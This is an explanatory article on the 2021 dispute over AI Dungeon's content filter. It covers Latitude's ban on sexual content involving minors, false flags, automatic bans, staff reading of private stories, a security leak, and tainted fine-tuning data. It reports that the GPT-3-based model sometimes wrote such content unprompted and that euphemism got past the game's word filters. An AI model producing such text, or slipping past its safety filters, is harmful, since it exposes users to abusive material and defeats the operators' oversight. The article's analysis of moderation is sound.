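# The AI Dungeon content filter dispute of 2021

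## AI Dungeon and the events of April to August 2021

AI Dungeon, made by the Utah startup Latitude, is a text adventure game in which a computer program writes the story as the player goes along. In late April 2021 Latitude began to filter players' stories for sexual content involving minors, including stories that players had never shared with anyone. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that supplied the program behind the game, had demanded action. Players who spoke to reporters mostly accepted a ban on such material but objected to the way Latitude enforced it, because the filter also stopped harmless stories and Latitude's employees would read what it flagged. In the same week an outside engineer disclosed that a security flaw had left every unpublished story open to strangers. In August Latitude changed the filter and stopped reading players' private stories.

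### How the game works

A player picks a setting, such as fantasy or a zombie invasion, and reads a short opening scene. The player then types what the character does, in any words, and the program writes the next passage. *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, an instalment of the series *50 Years of Text Games*, reproduces a session in which a wizard reaches a ruin in search of a magical book and learns that fire has destroyed it. When the player types a command to search for another book, the program writes that the wizard returns the next day and finds a small book with an old leather cover, a book that nobody at Latitude had put in the game.

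A player who dislikes a reply can undo it, rewrite it, or press a button for a different one. In the same session, one reply has the wizard feeling weak and tired after a strange experience. The player asks for another, and the wizard now feels stronger than ever before. The saved text, which alternates between the player's inputs and the program's replies, is called an adventure. It stays unpublished unless the player shares it. Players could also publish scenarios, which are opening situations for others to play, and Utah Business counted more than 70,000 public ones.

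The program that writes the replies is a language model. OpenAI trained it on a very large body of human writing, adjusting millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it could predict which words were likely to come next. Given the words "Would you prefer chicken or", it will probably supply "beef?" or "fish?". On each turn the game sends the model a stretch of the recent story (by 2020, the last eight exchanges), any facts the player has pinned, and the new input, and the model continues that text. It has no map of the dungeon or list of who is carrying what. The recent story includes the model's own earlier sentences as well as the player's, so an odd development that the player leaves in place will influence what follows.

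A language model as its developer first trains it, called a base model, can imitate almost any kind of writing found on the web. To make one write adventures, Nick Walton, the game's creator, trained it further on a smaller set of chosen texts, a step called fine-tuning. For the December 2019 version, he used multiple-choice stories scraped from ChooseYourStory.com. Fine-tuning changes what a model tends to write without removing what it learned before. Players found that AI Dungeon would also play Mahatma Gandhi in an interview if the opening text set up that scene.

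From mid-2020, the stronger versions of the game ran on a model hosted by OpenAI. Latitude paid to use it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Latitude's software sent the story text and OpenAI's software returned a continuation, so the text of private stories passed through OpenAI's systems during normal play. AI Dungeon's website and apps used a separate API to fetch saved stories from Latitude's database. The security flaw of April 2021 was in AI Dungeon's API.

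### From a student project to GPT-3

Walton was a student at Brigham Young University in Utah when he built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers and wanted a program that could act as the dungeon master, the player who narrates the world and decides what happens. The hackathon version used a small form of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. It offered players a menu of actions, many of them nonsense, and attracted a few thousand people.

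In November 2019 OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters compared with 117 million in the small version, and let anyone download it. Walton rebuilt the game around it, replaced the menu with an open text field, and released the new version online in December. At first people played it through a free Google service for researchers, which downloaded a five-gigabyte copy of the model each time someone started a game. Walton recalled in Game Developer that the bandwidth charges passed $20,000 within a few days. He took the game down until volunteers set up a way for players to share the files with each other.

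A hundred thousand people played AI Dungeon in its first week. Six weeks later, according to Utah Business, the game had more than a million players and more than six million stories. Walton founded Latitude with his brother Alan, and the company released web and mobile versions and sold subscriptions.

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It sold access to the model rather than releasing it, and gave Latitude early access. Walton told Publishers Weekly (2020) that when Latitude tried the model on some of its players, they clearly noticed a change and many offered to pay for it. Latitude released it to paying subscribers in July 2020 under the name Dragon. Walton's announcement, *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*, describes several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning on "AI Dungeon data", and a sample story that stayed coherent for hundreds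 of actions.

The arrangement suited OpenAI too. The company used AI Dungeon in its marketing materials as an example of what the technology could do, as Tom Simonite reported in Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). By then OpenAI reported on its website that the game had more than 20,000 players a day.

### Sexual content before the filter

The game produced sexual material from the start. In the first weeks, some players were pleased to find that the model wrote erotic scenes fluently. Others complained that it introduced sexual themes on its own, for example after they tried to travel by mounting a dragon. Within days of the December 2019 launch, Walton acknowledged the problem on the game's Reddit page. He wrote that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", and that the company was working on filtering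 technology. In the game's early months, players also reported publicly that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Screen Rant (2021) included similar accounts from players, who described innocent situations with child characters turning sexual unprompted.

The content problems began before GPT-3 arrived, although Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* dates them to its arrival. Walton's Reddit post came seven months before Dragon. GPT-3 seems to have improved the sexual writing, though. One veteran player told Wired that the game became noticeably more inventive with explicit themes, as it did with everything else.

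Latitude tried a few remedies. It added a "safe mode" that withheld replies containing certain words, though players could switch it off. Some players found that safe mode improved the erotica, because the model used analogy and euphemism instead. For a time in 2020, players also noticed a filter that replaced "rape" with "respect", but Latitude dropped it. When employees learned that a player had used the game to produce prohibited content, they banned that player. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

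As late as February 2021, Walton described a fairly relaxed policy to Utah Business. He said the company was still looking for ways to rein in unwanted sexual content, but it mainly wanted to let users avoid what they did not want to see and had no intention of policing their stories. The company introduced the filter about two months later.

### The chronology

- 18–19 April 2021: an engineer who posts as AetherDevSecOps found the flaw in AI Dungeon's own API, copied several days' worth of stories to demonstrate it, and alerted Latitude, which closed the hole.
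- 26 April: Latitude switched on a test version of the filter without telling players. Some of them began to get the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in the middle of a story, and speculation about censorship spread.
- 27 April: Latitude published a notice explaining the test. It declared zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors, promised to go on allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity, and admitted that it had given the community no warning.
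- 28 April: AetherDevSecOps, having waited until the hole was closed, published the security report.
- 5 May: Wired reported OpenAI's side, including its demand that Latitude take immediate action.
- 27 May: Latitude learned that about 100 excerpts from players' stories had appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, a help page that Latitude published later, traces them to a contractor working further down OpenAI's supply chain.
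- Mid-August: Latitude announced that it had agreed with OpenAI on a filter with fewer false flags, that is, fewer permitted passages wrongly marked as prohibited. In the same month it ended staff review, the reading of flagged stories by its employees.

Accounts differ by a day on when the filter went live. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (AetherDevSecOps, 2021) dates the filter to 27 April and the developers' statement about reading flagged stories to 28 April. Utah Business puts each a day earlier. More evidence supports 26 April for the filter. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, quotes the statement as beginning "Yesterday, we released a test system" and places it on a Tuesday, which fits a statement on 27 April and a release the day before. Utah Business also quotes a chat message from 26 April in which a player already argues about the ban.

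The statement of 28 April was probably separate from the notice. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, published on 30 April, mentions a later clarification that Latitude posted on its Discord server. Latitude explained there that employees who found a flag justified might then look at the same player's other stories, which matches AetherDevSecOps's description.

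### The scale of the revolt

Players protested on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and many left bad reviews in the app stores. The game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, had fallen to 2.6 and was still falling when Utah Business reported on it. Because players were lowering the score on purpose, it is better evidence of how many were angry than of how well the game worked for the average person. The 4.8 was a past high, so some of the drop may have come before the protests.

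The argument on the unofficial AI Dungeon Discord server became so heated that the volunteers who ran the server closed it temporarily, partly so they could sleep. Wired found many claims of cancelled subscriptions but gave no count, and it is unclear how much revenue Latitude lost. Some players who left looked for rival services, which were just starting up.

Vice put Latitude's staff at 20, or about one employee for every thousand daily players. Those employees had to repair the filter, review what it flagged and respond to players while dealing with the aftermath of a security breach.

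The part Latitude handled worst was answering its players. Utah Business reported that three weeks after the notice, the company had done nothing to address the community's concerns. Latitude did speak to the press. Walton told Vice in the first week that some flags had been errors and that the company would own its mistakes, and a spokesperson told Wired that Latitude was refining both the filter and the content rules. But players who wanted to know what would trip the filter, or who might be reading their stories, had to piece the answers together from press reports and the clarification on Discord.

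Latitude concedes in *OpenAI and Filters*, a later AI Dungeon help page, that it failed to explain clearly what was going on and why. It also wrote that OpenAI had to approve all communications at the time of the 4chan episode, and that approval was slow. If the same rule applied in late April, it would explain some of the silence, though Latitude has not said that it did.

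## The case for the filter made by OpenAI and Latitude

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the filter in two sentences. He told Wired that some content moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one," and said, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want." He gave no reasons, but they are fairly easy to infer from what OpenAI and Latitude did and later wrote.

Violence and profanity call for judgement, because a war novel may need both. Altman seems to have meant that sexual content involving minors is different because no context makes it acceptable, so OpenAI had nothing to weigh up. OpenAI was also more closely connected to the text than most toolmakers are, since GPT-3 generated the game's replies on OpenAI's systems, while the maker of a word processor supplies none of the words. Utah Business noted that most of the game's pornographic detail came from the AI,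 even where a player had prompted it. If a company is responsible for what its product writes, OpenAI was responsible for much of this material.

On this view, it makes little difference whether a story is private, because OpenAI's model still wrote it. Many players did distinguish between private and published stories. One of them, who goes by Mimi and claims to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that Latitude had betrayed the community by scanning and reading private fiction. Mimi and other critics said they could understand wanting to police what the public could see.

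The argument is strong, but it only covers what the model writes. If the wrong is that the model produces the material, Latitude can fix it by stopping the model from doing so. Banning players or reading their other stories needs a further reason. Latitude later adopted roughly this position. Its help page *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?* still bans content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, but says that the company enforces the ban through controls on the AI, without penalising players or compromising their privacy.

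### What Latitude banned

The notice of 27 April, quoted in Utah Business, banned sexual or suggestive content involving minors, child sexual abuse imagery, child sexual exploitation, and fantasy content that sexualises minors "or those who appear to be minors". The last phrase widened the ban, apparently to counter the defence that an invented character has no real age, or has whatever age the author states. But a text game only describes how characters look, so anyone applying the rule would have to infer their age from that description.

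Latitude presented continuing to allow adult material as a matter of principle. In a statement quoted by Screen Rant, it paired "freedom of thought and expression" with zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors. The test filter may have blocked more than the notice described. According to Utah Business, players found that it also stopped stories containing bestiality, which the quoted definition does not mention.

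Some players who accepted the ban feared what would follow. One wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that the company would go on to widen its rules arbitrarily. OpenAI did later widen its rules. Steven Adler, who led its product safety team in the spring of 2021, recalls in *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of a 2025 New York Times opinion article, that the company debated users' freedom for months and then prohibited erotic uses of its models altogether. By his account, the company's concerns were largely unrelated to the reason for the April ban. It worried about how strongly users became attached to chatbots, and about the danger of volatile sexual exchanges for people with mental health problems.

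### Two accounts of the discovery

OpenAI and Latitude each claim to have noticed the problem, and they also differ on what OpenAI then required.

| | OpenAI's account, in Wired | Latitude's account, on its AI Dungeon help page |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | OpenAI, through a new monitoring system | Latitude |
| When | April 2021 | Early 2021 |
| What they noticed | Players typing words that led the game to write prohibited content | Players publishing stories that contained it |
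| What followed | OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately | Latitude opened talks, and OpenAI changed its content policy |
| Which filter | Latitude must use OpenAI's | Latitude could quickly build its own or adopt OpenAI's |

Adler's article in DT Next supports OpenAI's version, since Adler describes discovering the problem while at OpenAI. What Latitude said in 2021 also fits that version better. A spokesperson told Wired that Latitude was working on "necessary changes" after OpenAI's warning. Latitude published its account later, on a page with a 2023 copyright date, when it had an interest in showing that it had not just waited for orders.

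Both accounts could still be true. Latitude may have come across published stories early in the year and raised them with OpenAI, whose new monitoring system then found much more. Either way, the companies were late, since players had publicly reported the problem in the game's first months.

If the problem had been limited to published stories, Latitude could have screened stories when players tried to share them, and critics like Mimi would have had less to object to. The case for filtering private play depends on OpenAI's account, in which the problem was what players asked the model to write, whether or not they published the result.

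### OpenAI's hold over Latitude

Latitude could not get GPT-3 from anyone but OpenAI, which had licensed the underlying technology only to Microsoft. Latitude describes OpenAI as its exclusive supplier of language models at the time.

OpenAI had also exempted Latitude from its usual filters, which let the company build a business with a paying audience for content those filters blocked. Wired reported that the engineer who found the security flaw analysed 188,000 adventures from April 2021 and found words suggesting explicit sexual content in 31 percent of them. A word search is a crude measure and doesn't show the characters' ages, but the result suggests that a filter against all sexual content would have interrupted roughly a third of the game's stories.

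Latitude says on its AI Dungeon help page that it wrote its own filter because OpenAI's filters ruled out sex and fantasy violence, both common in adventure games. It had to do this in "a very short time frame", and the company wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real".

In early May, however, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. The accounts may conflict because OpenAI withdrew the choice after Latitude switched on its own filter in late April and it went badly. Neither company has confirmed this, and it is unclear whose technology Latitude was using by August, when the two companies agreed on a filter.

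Latitude says it agreed with OpenAI's decision to prohibit the content, and its complaint is about the deadline. OpenAI had a reason to hurry, since its model might keep writing the material during any delay. But OpenAI was also partly responsible for the hurry, because it had waived its filters for Latitude and then advertised the game.

### Whether fictional text does harm

Because an invented story involves no real child, even someone who finds the material repellent can ask what harm a filter prevents. The question came up again when text-based companion services spread, and Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) collected answers from both sides in their Fortune report, *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*.

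Paul Bleakley, who studies online sexual abuse at the University of New Haven, made the gateway argument that simulated abuse may lead some people towards actual abuse by "lowering the bar of access". Jacob Appel, who directs ethics education in psychiatry at Mount Sinai, made the substitution argument that some people might use such text in place of pornography made by abusing real children. He would therefore be reluctant to regulate it, though he thought it too early for firm conclusions. The founder of the role-play service Chub, who makes money from hosting such material, also favours the substitution argument.

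These are expert opinions, and neither man cites a study in the article. Both effects could also occur, each in different people, and the question would then be which is larger. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) provides only a little evidence. It reports that some users have uploaded real abuse material while trying to draw the company's models into fictional sexual role-play. Those users combined fiction with real abuse material, but this does not show that one led to the other, or how common involvement with real abuse is among people who write only text.

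The case for filtering the model's output can be made without settling whether the stories cause harm. OpenAI can refuse to have its model write something without proving that it would hurt anyone, just as a ghostwriter can turn down a book. The question of harm matters more when a company wants to punish players or read their private stories.

OpenAI had less legal support than Latitude's term "child sexual abuse material" might suggest. Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, told Weiss and Sternlicht that when someone acts out fantasies with a computer at home and no real people are involved, "it's going to be hard to impose liability". Two other academics agreed, but all three were speaking about the United States in January 2024, so their opinion does not cover any statutes or rulings from 2025 and 2026. Publishing or selling such text may still carry legal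 risk, since American obscenity law can apply to written words as well as pictures.

OpenAI treats the two kinds of material differently. It bans users who try to get its models to write such fiction, and says that when apparent abuse material is involved, it reports the accounts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

### What OpenAI learned and built afterwards

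OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), by Adler and seven co-authors, describes what the company learned from two years of selling access to its models. It does not mention AI Dungeon, but several of its admissions apply closely to the dispute.

They write that OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware. It then caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including some it had not foreseen and others it had not expected to be so common. One of their examples, role-playing racist fantasies, resembles what happened in AI Dungeon. They also concede that OpenAI took longer to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy. That makes Latitude's claim that OpenAI changed its content policy in 2021 more believable.

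OpenAI's position is weakened by another admission, that it had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project rather than a product and had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. If OpenAI is responsible for what its model writes, it is also responsible for the data it trained the model on, and Latitude later named OpenAI's base model as one source of the prohibited text.

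By then OpenAI was building its own classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as erotic content, hate speech and violence. To make one, a developer has people label a collection of passages, then trains a model on them until it can score new passages. The developer can use the scores to block a model's output or to remove passages from the next model's training data. OpenAI acknowledged that it was hard to classify individual outputs reliably.

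In November 2021, according to TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages for labelling to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. Some passages described the sexual abuse of children in graphic detail. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and one told TIME of recurring visions after reading a passage. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, because it was traumatic.

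The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed workers in Kenya, added in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that some of the passages came from OpenAI's own models, which the company had prompted to generate the worst content they could. Hao attributes the project to OpenAI's plans to sell its models more widely and its fear of a public relations crisis if they produced hateful text. The AI Dungeon dispute, about seven months before the labelling began, was that kind of crisis, but neither Hao nor TIME connects it to the project.

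In its 2025 post on child safety, OpenAI now explicitly prohibits stories that place minors in sexually inappropriate or abusive situations, along with underage sexual role-play. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a request for a sexual story about a school pupil (OpenAI, 2025). In the response marked correct, the model refuses and offers a story without sexual detail, for instance about the psychological and legal consequences.

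The same document separately prohibits most adult erotica, a rule OpenAI was considering relaxing. That October, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to access erotica. After repeated delays, the plan still had no launch date in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article from the Brazilian news outlet Crítica. OpenAI has therefore been stricter about adult material than Latitude was in April 2021.

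Developers who use OpenAI's models still depend on its approval, though the procedure is now clearer. OpenAI tells a developer when it sees a user trying to produce abuse material, gives the developer a chance to ban that user, and cuts the developer off if the problem persists. In its undated guide *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI advises developers to plan safeguards at the earliest stage rather than add them to a finished product. It offers a moderation tool with a category for text that sexualises minors. It also asks developers to attach a coded identifier to each user's requests, partly so that one person's misuse is less likely to interrupt the whole company's access. All of this would have helped Latitude in 2021, when it had a finished game and at most a few weeks to add safeguards.

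### Players who left for open models

OpenAI could control GPT-3 because it ran the model on its own systems. It had no control over open models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. While Latitude stayed quiet, a new service called NovelAI was preparing to launch on one of these, GPT-Neo. The Utah Business reporter watched NovelAI's Discord server grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's notice, before the service had reached its first test version. Joining the server was free, so membership measures interest rather than paying customers. The members also included people who had left over privacy or false flags and did not want to write prohibited content.

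Chub, which opened in 2023, shows how little control a supplier may have. Its founder told Weiss and Sternlicht that he started it because Character.AI, a popular chatbot service, restricted what users could discuss. That July, Chub launched its own chat service on Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to build on. The site advertised itself to people OpenAI had banned. Subscriptions started at $5 a month, and the founder estimated revenue at more than $1 million a year. The site offered more than 500 scenarios involving the kind of content that Latitude had prohibited. The founder said he did not moderate the text users submitted for role-play.

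Meta's terms for Llama 2 forbade child exploitation, much as OpenAI's did. But developers who downloaded the model could run it without sending each story back to Meta, so Meta had no equivalent of the monitoring system that OpenAI credited with the discovery in 2021. A spokesperson said that Meta could revoke licences and report developers to the police, but gave Weiss and Sternlicht no example of it doing either.

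A filter at OpenAI could therefore stop OpenAI's model from writing the material, but people could still produce it elsewhere. This is a serious weakness if the filter is meant to reduce the total amount, and a smaller one if it is meant to keep a company from taking part. Latitude's later conduct suggests that it accepted the second purpose. It kept the ban even after it changed its main AI supplier and stopped depending on any single one, which ended OpenAI's hold over it. For stories that players publish, Latitude's *Community Guidelines* go further and exclude any mature content involving people under 18, "fictional or otherwise".

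## The players' case: false flags and text the AI wrote itself

Few of the players who spoke to the press wanted Latitude to lift the ban. The technology news site TechSpot reproduced a tweet of 1 May 2021 by a player called Sh1ptoast that began "Great idea, just a few problems". Sh1ptoast listed the invasion of privacy, a broken filter, a model that still wrote the prohibited content, Latitude's lack of openness, and doubt about whether any of this would protect a real person.

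Others worried about what Latitude would ban next. In a comment quoted by Utah Business, the Discord user who accepted the ban but expected Latitude to keep widening it also said that this made it hard to get invested in the product. An adventure could run to hundreds of actions, and a new rule could stop it partway through even if it had been acceptable when the player began.

Two players told Vice that they used explicit scenarios as something like therapy. One man explored BDSM (sexual play involving domination and restraint) in the game because his wife did not want to and he would not be unfaithful to her. Latitude still allowed adult material of this kind, so the filter should not have affected him. He complained of a "broken algorithm" that reacted to unrelated words and gave the company an excuse to invade his privacy.

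The other player, CabbieCat, was a survivor of child sexual assault and used the game to deal with that experience. CabbieCat valued being able to enter, pause or rewrite a scene, and did not feel that Latitude had made the changes to protect survivors.

CabbieCat's case is harder for Latitude to answer than an ordinary false flag, because even a filter that worked perfectly might have stopped these stories. The definition in the April notice covered anything sexual or suggestive involving minors, with no exception for survivors. Latitude's current rule, against content that promotes or glorifies exploitation, seems to leave more room for such stories. The two accounts show that the filter did harm beyond interrupting erotica, though they can't establish how well the game works as therapy or how many people used it that way.

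### How a word filter goes wrong

The best-known false flag involved the phrase "8-year-old laptop", which players told Wired had triggered a warning message. In TechSpot's version, the player turns the laptop on. A filter that looks for a child's age near a word with a sexual meaning would flag that sentence, because "turn on" can be sexual and the filter would not distinguish a laptop's age from a child's.

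A player called Kagamirin02 gave Vice two more examples. In one, the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle immediately after the player used a swear word. In the other, the player's character was a mother, and the filter stopped the AI from mentioning her children at all and blocked her from hugging them goodbye before work. A Reddit user posted a screenshot showing that the filter had flagged a question about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy", a phrase that includes a word for a child but nothing sexual.

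The filter also missed text that it should have blocked, and Vice found that some players had posted screenshots of it. A list of words will miss a passage that conveys a character's age or a sexual act in other language, and Latitude's ban also covered characters who only appeared to be minors. The game's older safe mode had a similar weakness, since the model's euphemisms could get past it.

All this fits a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that a program refuses to accept. Techdirt calls the filter a blocklist and refers to keyword searches. Latitude's descriptions vary. In April 2021 it called the filter an "automated system" and wrote of reviewing content that "the model" had flagged, which suggests a trained classifier. On its AI Dungeon help page about the episode, it later described "a simple filter solution" that was "poorly executed".

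The errors don't settle the question, because a classifier can fail in the same way. If nearly all the training passages that give a child's age are prohibited, it may learn to treat any age as a warning sign. Latitude does not seem to have published the filter's word list, if it had one, or how much of the story the filter checked at a time. Kagamirin02's second example suggests that the filter affected the AI's replies as well as the player's inputs, which agrees with Techdirt's account.

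According to another AI Dungeon help page, OpenAI was also having contractors label text, including AI Dungeon stories, to help it identify prohibited content. It is unclear whether this work contributed to the filter that players encountered in April.

Filters were still causing problems in adventure games years after Latitude's first attempt. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) reports that OpenAI's filters significantly affected some players in tests of a role-playing system, particularly during combat. It suggests running a model privately, without a restrictive filter.

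### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate filter will produce mostly false flags if prohibited content is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose players enter 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are prohibited. A filter that catches 90 percent of the prohibited inputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
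|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited inputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted inputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8 percent. For each correct flag, the filter produces about eleven false ones.

Even if the filter caught all 1,000 prohibited inputs, the share of correct flags would rise only to about 9 percent. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, without catching any more prohibited text, would raise the share to about 47 percent. The share also depends on how common prohibited text is. If 10,000 of the million inputs were prohibited, about 48 percent of the flags would be correct at the original error rates.

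The example also shows how players and reviewers could judge the same filter differently. In an article updated in June 2021, Screen Rant wrote that false flags "seem to be the exception". That is true in the invented example, where 99 percent of permitted inputs pass. But a player who enters 100 permitted inputs has about a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag, if each input carries the same independent risk. Real errors would be less evenly spread. A player whose character is a mother would run into the filter repeatedly, while one fighting dragons alone might never notice it.

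Neither company appears to have published a measured error rate, so outsiders can't tell how accurate these numbers are. Screen Rant's remark was an impression, and the players' screenshots aren't a fair sample because people share absurd flags and have good reason to keep quiet about correct ones. Latitude's own admission is better evidence, because the company had nothing to gain by exaggerating the problem. It conceded that false positives made it difficult even for players who understood OpenAI's policy to create stories.

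### Automatic bans

A false flag could get a player banned as well as interrupt a story. Latitude admits on its help page that the first version of the filters used "algorithmic banning" and that this banned some players by mistake, but it doesn't say how many. It is also unclear how many flags led to a ban. If one flag had been enough in the invented example, most of the banned players would probably have done nothing wrong.

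This is hard to reconcile with what Walton told Vice at the time. He said that after the automated system found a violation, a Latitude developer reviewed the case to check that the system was accurate. Perhaps Latitude reviewed only some cases, or reviewed them after the ban. Human review was the obvious way to catch the filter's mistakes, but it required an employee to read the story, which players also objected to.

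An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's case study claimed that players triggered an automatic ban by submitting the AI's own text back to it. The claim is unconfirmed, and one comment is weak evidence. It is at least technically plausible, because each request to the model included the AI's earlier replies. A filter that checked the whole request without recording who wrote each part could flag a player for text the model wrote.

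Latitude no longer flags, suspends or bans anyone for private single-player stories, according to the AI Dungeon guidebook.

### How the model came to write it

Players had long reported that the model added children to sexual scenes unprompted. If it did, the likely cause was its training, which players did not control.

Walton told Utah Business that the maker of an ordinary game starts with nothing and programs each thing that can happen, whereas with a language model everything is possible from the start and the developer has to work out how to add limits. The reporter, who had no account to defend, had discovered this on a first play with safe mode off, when a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom quickly became extremely graphic. This was a single session, and the article does not suggest that it involved minors.

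In *AuroraPurgatio*, a pseudonymous player called Aurora analysed training data from a fine-tuning file recovered from Latitude's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The file contained 93 hand-picked interactive stories. Aurora searched it with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters, and found the kinds of content that Latitude had now banned.

Aurora accepted that the stories were legally protected speech, but objected that Latitude had trained its model on them and was now punishing players when similar material appeared in their games. The small size of the file makes this more serious, because one story among 93 has far more influence during fine-tuning than one web page has among the billions of words in a base model's training data.

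A pattern search can show that the file contained such passages, but it is a poor way to measure their share of the file because, like a word filter, it has trouble with context. It also doesn't show which versions of the game used the file. According to Aurora, both the GPT-2 and GPT-3 versions did, but the link to GPT-3 was inferred from characters in the file who kept appearing in players' stories.

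Some evidence supports the inference. According to *2019*, writers on ChooseYourStory.com, the source of the original training stories, also noticed their characters' names appearing suspiciously often in AI Dungeon. Walton confirmed on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020) that Latitude had fine-tuned the GPT-3 version on text adventures, though he did not name the file. The AI Dungeon announcement of that version mentions only "AI Dungeon data".

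The characters could have carried over in other ways. That data may have included players' stories from the GPT-2 period, which already featured the same characters. GPT-3 could also have learned the names from the web. Walton disclosed in the same posts that GPT-2 still wrote the first passage whenever a player supplied a custom opening, so some of the names may have come from the older model. None of these explanations makes the players responsible, but they leave doubt about this file.

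Latitude later acknowledged on its help page that community members had found unsafe data in "the AI Dungeon finetune" and that it should have screened the data better. It removed the unsafe material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data. The game therefore continued to produce prohibited text, and Latitude banned some players for content they had not written.

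Latitude's admission about fine-tuning is convincing because it counts against the company. Its claim about the base model shifts some of the blame to OpenAI, and Latitude doesn't explain how it knew this. It may have inferred it from what the model repeatedly wrote. The claim is still likely, because OpenAI later said it could have filtered GPT-3's training data more aggressively.

Walton's 2020 posts also show that Latitude knew the model's output needed to be restricted. He wrote that the company disabled certain tokens, the words or pieces of words a model uses to build text, partly to make the output safer. The model could still express the same ideas with other tokens.

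### Players who sought the content

OpenAI's monitoring and Latitude's earlier bans indicate that some players did want the prohibited material, and Latitude said that some published it. Publishing a story takes a deliberate step, so the model's tendency to produce such material is a poor excuse for publishing it.

The sources disagree about how much of the material was deliberate. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) says users produced much of it on purpose, but notes that the model also produced such text seemingly unprompted. TechSpot thought deliberate use was the smaller part, "although some tried". Neither gives a count, and Latitude declined to tell Wired even how many adventures contained any sexual content.

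Counting violations would also be difficult. A player can type something innocent and get a prohibited reply. Deleting the reply is good evidence that the player did not want it, while carrying on suggests some acceptance, even though the model wrote the first such sentence. A ban for the model's first unwanted reply would give the player no chance to delete it. Latitude could often have seen from the saved adventure whether the player or the AI introduced a theme, but players could also edit the AI's replies, which made that record less reliable.

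*The Ethics of AI in Games* recommends that developers set out a chain of responsibility for what a model writes and give players tools to deal with unwanted content. AI Dungeon already had an undo button, but players had no assurance that using it would count in their favour.

In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the title of *Incident 402* begins "Players Manipulated GPT-3-Powered Game", and the description also holds players responsible. But an automated classification on the same page lists the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional". The entry relies on a single Wired article, so neither attribution of blame adds evidence. It lists Latitude as the harmed party and does not mention players who lost their accounts by mistake.

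### The change in August 2021

In mid-August Latitude announced that it had agreed with OpenAI on a new way to handle flags. Until then, a player whose input triggered OpenAI's filter could not continue. Latitude's software would now send the flagged request to its own AI models instead, so the story could go on. The announcement, which Techdirt quotes, refers to "OpenAI's filter", so OpenAI's technology was probably screening the game by then.

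Latitude had already divided work between models in 2020, when it used GPT-2 for those custom openings. The new arrangement met OpenAI's main need, since GPT-3 would no longer answer requests that OpenAI's filter had flagged. Latitude could apply its own narrower rules to the rest of the story, and it told players they could continue without filters that went beyond its content policies. It still banned sexual content involving minors, though it is unclear how it enforced the ban on its own models.

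Latitude acknowledged that players whose requests went to its own models would face slower processing. A false flag from OpenAI's filter now delayed the next passage rather than stopping the game as it had before.

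## Staff review, the data leaks and the privacy of stories

A mistaken flag could also lead a Latitude employee to read a private story. Under rules that Latitude posted on Discord and Vice reported, an employee would read a flagged story to see whether the filter was right. The employee would stop reading if the flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, might check the player's other stories for signs of prohibited use.

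Latitude gave three reasons for this: to improve the filter, to enforce its policies and to comply with the law. It did not say which law. To improve the filter, a reviewer would need to read only the flagged passage and enough of the story to judge it. Reading the player's other stories was for enforcing the policies. Latitude later gave a fourth reason on its AI Dungeon help page about the dispute, saying that OpenAI had required it to moderate players' stories manually.

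Nick Walton told Vice that employees looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service. This can't be quite right, because under the Discord rules an employee had to open a story to find out whether it broke the terms. If most flags were false, most of the stories that employees opened had not broken the terms. The number of stories opened may still have been small, since Latitude had only about 20 employees, but the company gave no figure.

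Vice compared the stories to a diary. The man who used the game to explore BDSM told Vice that he had valued having a place to write without fear of judgement. CabbieCat, the abuse survivor, told Vice that players felt exposed and humiliated, as if they had discovered "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

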